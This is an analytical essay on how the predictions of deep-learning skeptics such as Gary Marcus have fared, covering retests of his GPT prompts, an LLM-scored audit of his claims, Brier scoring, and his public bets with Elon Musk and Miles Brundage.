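# How the predictions of deep-learning skeptics have been scored

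## What the skeptics predicted and how a forecast is scored

Deep learning is a way of building AI in which a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections, learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It has been the best-known AI technique since 2012. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn to predict text and then usually receive further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers), data and computing power. Some people in the field expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability.

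Deep-learning skeptics predict that neural networks trained on data will fall short of specific abilities, or will need other methods to reach them. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check, and bloggers, forecasters and the skeptics themselves have reached quite different verdicts on them. They disagree partly about AI, but much of the remaining disagreement is about what the skeptics actually claimed and how to score a prediction made without a date or a probability.

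The best-known deep-learning skeptic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and he has criticized neural networks in print since the 1990s.

### Marcus's claims from 2012 to 2024

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a neural network to get the best results yet on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs. Marcus responded in The New Yorker that November. He wrote that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", a line he quoted again in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022). The word "necessarily" left open how far deep learning could go. More specifically, he wrote that deep learning lacked ways to represent causes, would probably struggle with abstract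 ideas such as "sibling", and had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences".

Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) lists ten limits of deep learning, nine of them under headings that include the words "thus far". According to the paper, deep learning needed a lot of data, and what it learned was shallow and transferred poorly to new situations. It had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence, and it struggled with open-ended inference. It was opaque, made little use of prior knowledge, could not inherently tell causation from correlation, and presumed a largely stable world. Its answers could not be fully trusted, and it was difficult to engineer with.

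Most of the list rested on one argument about the difference between interpolating among known examples and extrapolating beyond them. Marcus illustrated it with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled even numbers they had not seen but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network would return 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so training had never required the last digit to be 1. Adding units or layers did not help. Marcus saw the same weakness in the networks of 2017, citing work by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. When they inserted a distracting sentence into reading-comprehension passages, mean accuracy across sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%.

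Marcus cautiously suggested that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He was firmer that it "must be supplemented by other techniques" if the field was to reach AGI. His leading candidate was the hybrid or neurosymbolic system, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, such as code or formal logic. He wanted to keep using deep learning, but as "one tool among many".

The magazine Nautilus published Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported "scaling laws", regular relations between the scale of a language model and how well it predicts text. Marcus objected that predicting words is a poor stand-in for comprehension, so the laws might describe the wrong thing. He also objected that they were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's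 law in chip-making arguably had. The title is unhedged, but in the passage central to later disputes Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and were "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". As evidence he pointed to models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 whose gains had begun to falter on some measures, including truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

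He wrote that "hybrid AI, not deep learning alone (nor symbols alone)" seemed the best way forward. He already defined hybrids broadly, counting AlphaGo, the Go program from Google-owned DeepMind, as one because it combined neural networks with tree search, a symbolic technique from the 1950s.

In March 2024 Marcus graded the essay line by line in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and found it "right on the money". He granted that "scaling has undeniably helped", and said he would slightly soften the title to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them. He restated his thesis as "LLMs on their own are not the answer to AGI".

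The essay contains both that thesis and the 2022 sentence about scaling limits, but they are different claims. If returns to scale were already running out in 2022, the models of the next few years should have disappointed, so a run of much better ones counts against Marcus. If the claim is only that scaled-up LLMs will not suffice for AGI, even enormous improvement doesn't refute it unless they reach AGI. Readers who take the title as the forecast are scoring the claim about returns to scale. Marcus is scoring the claim about AGI, since he later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not get there.

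### Five kinds of claim

Sorting the claims by kind helps, because different evidence counts against each.

Some of the skeptics' claims describe a fault in an existing system. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at NYU, gave GPT-3 the opening of a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. As Marcus recounted in the Nautilus essay, GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. To rebut this as a description of GPT-3, a critic would have to show that the answer was a fluke, for instance by running the same prompt many times or rewording it. The description remains true even if a newer model gets the story right. But the newer model's success weakens the inference readers tend to draw from such examples, that the fault belongs to the method, and here "thus far" makes it hard to tell how much Marcus had committed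 to.

A forecast is easier to refute when it has a deadline. Around the start of 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the year in *Review of past predictions*. One was that AI would replace less than 10% of the work force, and probably less than 5%. A reliable count above 10% at the end of December would have refuted it, but that count would have required a definition of when a worker has been replaced. His forecast for 2026 was that AGI would not arrive that year or the next. It remains open until the end of 2027, and an agreed definition of AGI is even more important for scoring it.

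Other skeptics have claimed that a method can never do something. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for helping to develop deep learning. In 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he and the researcher Jacob Browning argued in *AI and the limits of language* that a system trained on language alone would not come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat ..." (quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site). LeCun also used the ladder image that year, saying without Marcus's hedge that "there's no way this ladder is going to get us there". In April 2026 he was still telling an audience that human-like AI needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

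One counterexample would disprove a claim of this kind, but no amount of waiting can prove it. Each year without human-level AI is consistent with LeCun's view, but equally consistent with the view that the method needs more time. As Browning and LeCun worded it, the claim also covers only models trained on "language alone", so a model that learned from images as well as text would not be a counterexample, whatever it can do.

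The same difficulty is greater for claims about "pure" LLMs. In April 2026, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus praised Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and insisted that it "is NOT a pure LLM". Leaked source code included a 3,167-line component of ordinary if-then rules with 486 branch points, which Marcus took as vindication of his case for neurosymbolic AI. He added that any system that calls code is handing part of the work to symbolic AI. By that definition, few current products could count against him, since most can run code or search the web, and their successes count in favor of hybrids.

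Marcus's treatment of AlphaGo in 2022 shows that he did not invent the broad definition to escape a refutation. But a claim that almost no available system can test has little content as a forecast. A bare network, with no tools and no hand-written control program, could refute it by reaching the ability in question. Marcus also made a causal claim that is easier to test, that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. One test would be to put an older, smaller model inside the same if-then rules. If most of the performance vanished, the rules alone would not account for most of it. In an open letter to LeCun, Marcus himself called his positive conjectures about how AI should be built the "most difficult to confirm or reject".

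The outcome of a financial forecast is not evidence for or against a skeptic's technical claims, such as those about whether LLMs can reason. In August 2024 Marcus wrote, in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, that he had just finished an article predicting a collapse in 2025 but now thought it was "likely before the end of the calendar year". By a collapse he meant that investors would stop putting in money at the old rate and that companies worth billions might fold. Continued heavy investment through December counts against that forecast, and OpenAI raised money that autumn at a valuation above $150 billion. In his New Year review, Marcus conceded that he had been "flat out wrong about investors".

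### Resolution criteria, calibration and the Brier score

Scoring a forecast fairly requires resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that decide whether it came true. *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a question on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, lacks such criteria. Some of the predictions it lists are close to checkable, such as the prediction that driverless taxis will operate in fewer than half of the world's cities of over 100,000 people. Others depend on who is judging, such as the prediction that profit margins for LLMs "will be slim". The user who posted the question planned to settle it by "general consensus", admitted that this was not well defined, and declined to bet for that reason.

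Marcus has sometimes made predictions that are easier to score. His 2018 paper proposed challenges for AI, including playing many games while carrying over what it learned from one to the next. A system that learned each game separately would not count. The challenge has a real criterion but no deadline. He later agreed to fixed terms and dates, both for five tasks he set in 2022 and in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

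The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected to the demand for a fixed benchmark. Defending Marcus and Davis in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples avoid the* [same failures], he wrote that "it doesn't make sense in science to set up a single benchmark" for good. He is right about research, because researchers need sharper tests as understanding grows, and a model can pass one test for the wrong reasons. But a critic who may choose a new test after each success can never be scored as wrong. Fixing several tests beforehand would address most of Pinker's concern.

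Two measures assess a forecaster's stated confidence once the outcomes are known. The first is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who says 50% about questions that go each way half the time is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing. The Brier score is stricter. It is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

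A critic who gives 95% to a claim scores 0.95², or 0.9025, if the claim fails and 0.05², or 0.0025, if it comes true. Ten such forecasts with five failures average 0.4525, which is much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%.

If the critic adds 90 truisms at 99% confidence each and all of them come true, each one adds only 0.0001 to the total, and the average over the hundred forecasts falls to about 0.045. The score now looks excellent, although the critic knows no more than before. Calibration also improves spuriously, with 95 of 100 forecasts correct at an average stated confidence of 98.6%. Comparing people on identical questions fixes this. A rival who says 50% on the ten hard questions and 99% on the truisms scores about 0.025, which still beats the critic's 0.045.

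A forecaster can pad a list this way without meaning to. Marcus's "high confidence" predictions for 2025 included one that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue throughout the year. Three more were that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would each persist, and these would very likely have all come true or all failed. Marcus counts sixteen of the seventeen as correct, which means less than the same score on seventeen separate and uncertain questions.

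His labels of high, medium and low confidence are still more than most skeptics have offered. Few gave any probabilities, so anyone who wants a Brier score has to infer them from tone, and the result can depend more on the inference than on the forecast. Suppose two scorers judge the 2022 claim that deep learning was running into scaling limits to be false. One might infer 95% confidence from the title, for a penalty of 0.9025, while the other might infer 60% from the sentence with "may" and "perhaps", for a penalty of 0.36.

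## Checking Marcus's claims after the fact

Scorers who check only whether Marcus's claims turned out to be true don't have to guess at probabilities. Marcus has shown language models failing on particular prompts, and several people have given those prompts to newer models. Dave Goldblatt, a newsletter writer, instead collected the testable claims in nearly four years of Marcus's posts and had language models judge them.

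### Alexander's retest of GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient. He praised the fluency of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, and its ability to stick to a topic. He then gave it the beginnings of simple sentences to finish. For two trophies plus one more, GPT-2 gave a total of five. For one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It also wrote that someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos speaks fluent Creole.

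Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on whether learning from data alone can produce understanding, because it had 1.5 billion parameters, 40 gigabytes of training text and almost no built-in knowledge. These failures led him to write, "So far it has failed", and he thought it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reran nine of the failed prompts on the newest version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet* (2022). The model now correctly answered three trophies, four cookies and Greek. It still failed a prompt about keys left in a pub, answering that they were in the speaker's purse. Alexander counted five to seven of the nine answers as correct, depending on how strictly they were graded. To check whether OpenAI had patched the published prompts, he also tried a similar example for each, and found no sign that it had.

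The range of scores comes from prompts that have no single right completion. GPT-3 made a speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, fluent in Spanish, and Alexander defended this by arguing that native English speakers rarely say they are fluent in English. When he reworded the prompt to ask about a first language, the model answered English. His objection is reasonable for some of Marcus's original prompts, which were quiz questions written as story openings. But Alexander also marked generously, giving full credit to a completion in which a speaker who had grown up in Hamburg spoke fluent German but was "not a native speaker".

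Alexander took a second batch of six prompts from Marcus and Davis (2020), *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article about the original GPT-3. In one of them, a host has to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. The original GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half, while the 2022 version had the host take the legs off the table. Alexander gave the 2022 version 4.5 out of 6 on the batch, including half a point for the prompt about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court.

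Alexander concluded that Marcus's examples could not show a permanent limit, because newer models kept getting them right within a year or two. He allowed that Marcus might still be right that such a limit exists. The same pattern led Alexander to bet a reader that image generators would improve.

Davis and Marcus then reran the whole 2020 set, including the prompts GPT-3 had originally got right. Their paper, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), reported that successes had risen only from 45% (71 of 157 tests) to 50% (40 of 80). Some answers had become worse, which Alexander could not have found because he retested only failures. For example, when asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, GPT-3 answered seven in 2020, which was correct, but five in the rerun.

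Retesting only the prompts a model failed can make it seem to have improved when it hasn't. If a model gets each prompt right half the time, at random, a retest of six failures will produce about three successes even if the model hasn't improved. Alexander's 4.5 out of 6 is only a little better.

The fuller rerun is not decisive either. With samples this small, a five-point gain is compatible with a modest decline or an improvement of nearly twenty points. The critics also graded their own test, and they graded it strictly. For example, they failed a sensible answer about eating soup without a spoon because it went on to suggest asking for a fork. They did acknowledge that the 2022 model gave far fewer bizarre answers, an improvement that is mostly not reflected in a count of successes.

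### Fixed examples and classes of error

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus conceded that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think the underlying fault had gone away. He thought the models still lacked "cognitive models of the world", meaning internal representations of objects, people and causes, and were only matching patterns in more text. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected the same. He and Marcus disagreed about whether errors would keep getting rarer until few were left.

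A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's two batches. Picking the best of many attempts cannot plausibly explain this result, because a model with an even chance of getting each prompt right would get all 15 right only about once in 33,000 attempts.

By then, however, the prompts had been public for years and might have entered the training data. Marcus complained in Communications of the ACM that OpenAI's secrecy about that data left outsiders unable to explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures. One commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained on his questions. Another replied that the published copies mostly came with GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on them should not lead a model to the right ones. A third had reworded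 a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is some evidence against memorization, but a convincing check would need many new questions of the same kinds, written after training had ended.

Marcus returned to the issue in December 2024, when the technology journalist Casey Newton published an essay criticizing AI skepticism and Marcus in particular. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus accused Newton of missing the difference between improving on one example and failing on "a general class of errors". He wrote that none of the weaknesses in causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning had been "remotely robustly solved".

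The distinction is sound, since a pupil who has memorized the answer to one multiplication problem has not learned to multiply. But Marcus did not say what error rate would count as a robust solution, so he can always point to a remaining failure. A commenter on the GPT-4 post had suggested a fairer test. If a class of problems will stay hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark from it that models keep failing. Marcus had already introduced a pilot benchmark at a conference in December 2019, on which GPT-2 scored about 20.6%. Giving each later model new questions in the same format would directly measure its performance on that class of problems.

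In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders. He added that avoiding them would not show that the models were approaching AGI. Results on the published prompts have largely contradicted his doubt. His second point still holds, because a list of questions that a weak model once failed covers very little of what people can do.

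Marcus also told Newton that he did not hold the view Newton associated with him, that superintelligence may never arrive and that LLMs will go the way of NFTs. He expected AGI to come, though not soon, from hybrid systems in which LLMs would be one tool. His 2018 paper supports him on the role of LLMs, so a scorecard that marks him wrong because LLMs are still around is scoring a forecast he didn't make. In the same reply, though, he made a forecast of his own, writing that he would "bet a lot" on the returns from LLMs diminishing "now or very soon".

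### The 2025 retest and the choice of model

The result of a retest can also depend on which model the critic originally used. In *ChatGPT in Shambles*, from early February 2025, Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of US states with their population and income. It left out more than half the states. After he complained, it produced a longer list that omitted Alaska. It then counted nine vowels in "British Columbia", which has six, and treated "h" as a vowel in "Northwest". Marcus asked whether AGI could be imminent if AI could not manage his simple tables.

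In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, repeated the exercise with o1, an OpenAI model available for $20 a month. o1 is a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It listed all 50 states and added a column for population density without apparent trouble. Todd changed the vowel test, asking about the states already in the table instead of the Canadian provinces because, he wrote, he was running out of patience. He expected some figures in the table to be wrong, and claimed only that Marcus's errors had not reappeared.

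Todd's post does not refute Marcus's description of the free product, which many people were using. But it weakens his inference from that product to the prospects for AGI, because the best available model is more relevant to that question. Results also varied between companies. A reader of Marcus's newsletter who ran Marcus's queries on several models reported that OpenAI's o3 succeeded on the first attempt, while a Google model twice failed to finish.

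### Goldblatt's audit of 2,218 claims

Retests cover only the claims someone thought worth retesting. In March 2026 Goldblatt published a dataset meant to cover the rest. According to *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, it contains 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, judged on the evidence as of March 2. Anthropic's Claude extracted and scored the claims. ChatGPT separately compared 164 broader themes with AI companies' documentation, as a more conservative cross-check.

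Where the evidence allowed a verdict, Marcus was right more often than wrong, but the results differed greatly by subject. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site's front page, Goldblatt said that 57% of 120 claims about hallucination (fluent but false output) were rated as supported, while 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble were rated as contradicted. Goldblatt thought Marcus's specific technical criticisms were sharp. The evidence went most heavily against Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which he made more often as the contradictions accumulated.

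Readers quickly found problems with the scoring. The repository states that no human had verified the verdicts. Goldblatt replied that Claude and ChatGPT agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws and the bubble, and that anyone could spot-check the public data. One critic asked why readers should do the work he had skipped. The models' agreement is also limited evidence that the verdicts are right, because two language models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes. Goldblatt admitted that he had no good answer to the objection that using an LLM to score claims about LLMs is circular.

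Another reader looked for the evidence behind the verdicts and found none. Claude had cited no source when it marked as supported a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt replied that evidence existed, including federal investigations, but conceded that the dataset did not contain it: "Right now it's just 'Claude said so.'" He called the result closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict", but argued that the distribution of verdicts across a group of claims could still be informative. That holds only if the errors are roughly random, because a judge that systematically favors cautious statements would distort every group in the same direction.

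Truisms distort the overall accuracy figure the most. One claim marked as supported is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand, which Marcus presumably said about a generated image. Each truism counts as much as a forecast about the whole industry. Goldblatt called the overall accuracy "a distraction". One commenter proposed discounting a true claim when Marcus uses it to support a false one, which would address part of the problem. Another pointed out that an audit of statements cannot catch omissions. This commenter thought Marcus makes few errors about the models' achievements in mathematics and science because he says little about them, and gave as an example the work by Claude that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had just written up.

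The audit is a useful index to what Marcus wrote and how his emphasis changed. The gap between subjects is believable because a reader would expect it, but the exact percentages deserve little weight until someone checks a random sample by hand.

### The hybrid-system defense

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus defends his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. He argues that AI kept improving because developers adopted the hybrid systems he had called for, while scaling alone fell short. By his account, GPT-2 was a pure LLM, but o3 is a hybrid whenever it writes a Python program and has an ordinary interpreter run it.

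The essay cites two kinds of evidence that such tools help. Apple researchers had made models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, without running code. Performance broke down at eight rings, where the shortest solution takes 255 moves. Another group let o3 use code and got much better results. Marcus also pointed to a chart from the launch of Grok 4, the largest model from Elon Musk's xAI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, scores without tools appeared to level off as training increased, and scores with tools were far higher. He acknowledged that the units on the training axis were unclear. The chart therefore shows that tools helped, but not how fast returns were falling.

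Marcus's opponents did reject hybrids. The essay quotes Hinton telling an audience in 2018 that recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Scientific American reports that LeCun called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with neural-network learning. It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who said adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". In 2023, OpenAI gave its models a Python interpreter, an approach Marcus had favored and Hinton had mocked.

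The defense is weaker when one compares today's products with Marcus's detailed proposals. In 2018 he suggested joining deep learning, "which excels at perceptual classification", to symbolic systems, "which excel at inference and abstraction". *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed a "hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach, centered around cognitive models". In a programming agent such as Claude Code, the neural network interprets the request, decides what to try and writes the program. Conventional software carries out those decisions, reports errors and enforces limits. The network now does much of the inference that Marcus had assigned to symbolic systems.

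Marcus partly recognized this gap in April 2026, when he described neurosymbolic AI as only the starting point of his 2020 program and said that one of the program's four parts had come to pass. A month later, he made a much larger claim in a post on X, calling Claude Code's success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001" (Marcus, 2026).

Critics answer that Marcus has relabeled his opponents' success as his own. In a Hacker News thread on the 2025 essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter wrote that counting a Python interpreter as a victory "looks like a surrender". The blog essay *On Gary Marcus* is more sympathetic, since it regards hybrids as the best interim approach, but it complains that the field has moved closer to Marcus's goal only through "precisely the methods he does not advocate".

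Marcus had defined hybrids broadly before ChatGPT existed, so it is unfair to accuse him of relabeling when he cites his general support for them. The accusation does fit his claim of complete vindication, because someone who predicted in 2020 that a much larger LLM would learn to write and use programs would have described Claude Code better than someone who expected engineers to build in explicit cognitive models.

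### What drove the gains by 2026

The hybrid defense of the "wall" forecast depends on where the improvement came from. Marcus told the World Science Festival that most recent progress had come from the "harness", the ordinary software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. He has counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in Claude Code. Those counts don't measure how much of the performance depends on that software.

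One programmer's experience supports Marcus up to a point. Beckett (2026), in *The Harness Is The Product (and Other Hot Takes)*, described using AI coding tools on his own projects for nine months. He found OpenAI's GPT-5.4 surprisingly good in Cursor, a rival company's code editor, but less impressive in OpenAI's own ChatGPT. He concluded that the harnesses, the software around the models, had become more interesting than the models. This is one user's impression, but he compared the same model in different software, which is the right comparison for judging how much the software matters.

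Marcus's statement that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" is hard to reconcile with the events of November 2025, when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes Opus 4.5 together with the Claude Code harness as a key moment for AI-assisted programming, and quotes the programmer Simon Willison on models crossing "an invisible capability line" that opened up much harder problems. Claude Code had already been available for months, so if the harness accounted for nearly all of its performance, a new model should not have made such a difference. However, Anthropic was also updating the harness, so the new model may not explain all of the improvement.

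Models can improve without the kind of scaling Marcus attacked. In his 2025 essay, he says his 2022 target was the scaling of data and computing power for pretraining, the text-prediction stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and they adjust its parameters to favor the attempts that score well. Todd described reasoning models as LLMs with "a bunch of extra reinforcement learning", and a participant in the frontpage thread thought most current progress came from that stage. These are opinions, and neither person broke down the gains.

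If they are right, Marcus has a good case that larger pretraining runs were not enough. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI, and Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need". But reinforcement learning of this kind is still deep learning. Its scores may come from a conventional program, such as a set of software tests, which gives symbols a part in the training, but what the model learns is stored in the parameters of a neural network.

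The forecast that deep learning was hitting a wall has failed if a wall would have stopped large improvements. Marcus's December 2024 forecast of diminishing returns from LLMs also looks poor after the jump of November 2025. He could defend it by counting only the returns to pretraining, but his forecast was about LLMs in general, and users cannot see how much of that jump came from pretraining.

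## Bets and public challenges with fixed terms

The two sides of a bet agree in advance on what would count against them. Marcus never set such terms for his forecasts that deep learning would hit a wall or reach diminishing returns, but he has proposed several bets, the best known of them to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

In May 2022 Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000 against that prediction. He predicted five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029, adapted from his work with Ernest Davis: explain the characters and their motives after watching a film, do the same after reading a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code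 from a plain-language description, and turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed three of the five tasks. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and others joined in. Within days, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced a $500,000 pool in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk did not reply. Two years later, Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three tasks. That is a fair requirement for a test of generality, but it also made Marcus less likely to lose.

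In *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), Alexander reported that forecasts on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, favored Musk on the five tasks. He thought anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by accepting the bet.

Musk next made a bolder guess, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, and announced in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh had raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't answer, and 2025 ended without such an AI. In August 2026 he forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he had offered another $1 million bet and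 again got no answer.

Marcus would have won the 2024 bet, but the win would have been weak evidence for his own views. He admitted in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that in Musk's place he wouldn't have taken it either. To win, Musk needed AI to match the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, so Marcus only had to find one kind where it fell short. Someone who expected scaling alone to produce AGI in 2027 would also have won by betting against Musk.

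A useful test needs a question on which the skeptic and an ordinary optimist disagree. Marcus and Alexander came close to such a test in June 2022, when they put probabilities on the same statements. *Gary Marcus*, a page of extracts from Alexander's blog, lists their numbers. Marcus put the chance of reaching full AGI without a paradigm shift at 10% and Alexander put it at 40%. For reaching it without some form of symbol manipulation, Marcus gave 20% and Alexander 66%. If AGI arrived without a paradigm shift, Marcus's Brier score on the first statement would be 0.81 and Alexander's 0.36. But nobody can settle that statement without a deadline and a definition of "paradigm shift".

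### The bet with Miles Brundage

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage announced a bet on ten tasks. Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years, expected fast progress. They took the tasks from the lists Marcus had written for Musk and left out physical ones such as cooking. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

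A panel of judges, approved by both men, will decide the outcome. The judges have broad discretion and may take months. They will assess whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, using about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide. A task can therefore count even if nobody has built a system for it, for instance because it has no commercial value. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

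At face value, Brundage breaks even when p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000, where p is his probability of winning. That gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. At that probability, his expected loss would be more than $16,000.

Marcus and Brundage both pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so charities will receive $22,000 and the winner only chooses which ones. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they look, and no evidence of Marcus's. The text of the bet says not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

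Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks, but three of them are extremely hard: a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. Even if AI can do the other seven, he loses unless it can also do one of these. Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17% chance of winning, but they gave a 96% chance that AI would be able to do more than two of the five tasks from 2022 before 2030. The later deadline explains some of that difference, but the choice of tasks probably explains much of it.

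Alexander complained in January 2025 that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. He thought Marcus's public statements sounded like "modern AI is mostly hype", while the bet was about work that hardly any human can do. He worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but not quite write the book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. In fact, the discovery and the seven easier tasks would be enough for Brundage to win, so failing at the book alone would not decide the bet for Marcus. But Alexander is right that Marcus could win even if AI progressed faster than most optimists expected.

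### How the criteria change the proof task

The wording of a single task can matter as much as the choice of tasks. In 2022 Marcus asked for "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature", translated into a form suitable for symbolic verification. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, and after he discussed them with Davis, a footnote to the bet narrowed the task. Under the footnote, the judges should use only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. They should pick 20 papers from different areas, and the AI must succeed on all 20.

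Manifold's market *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* covers the same task under different rules. The AI must handle at least 75% of the proofs in mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2029, and the market's creator decides whether it has. By late 2025, traders had raised their estimated probability from 70% to 83%.

A system that handled exactly 75% of papers would meet Manifold's standard, but with the same success rate on the bet's restricted papers, it would have about a 0.3% chance of getting 20 out of 20. Even a 95% success rate would give it only about a 36% chance. But Manifold's version can also be harder, since it doesn't exempt research that depends on theorems nobody has formalized. A system that always succeeded within the existing libraries but always failed outside them could pass the bet's test and fail Manifold's. The market's 83%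 therefore can't be read as the chance that Brundage gets this task.

### The ten tasks in late 2026

At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated forecasts, marked this correct and judged that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task. Unlike some of his other high-confidence predictions, this was not a truism, since at one point in 2025 Manifold traders gave a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four by December.

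On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The next day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) added that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. He may be right that nobody has completed a full trial of any task, but several could still count because the judges will assess what is feasible rather than what has been demonstrated.

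The game task is a good example. In his own post, he quoted the ARC Prize's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, scored 63%, or 99% with a different harness, and did better than humans on 96% of the levels. Commercial video games are longer and more varied than these puzzles. In July, before Astra, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

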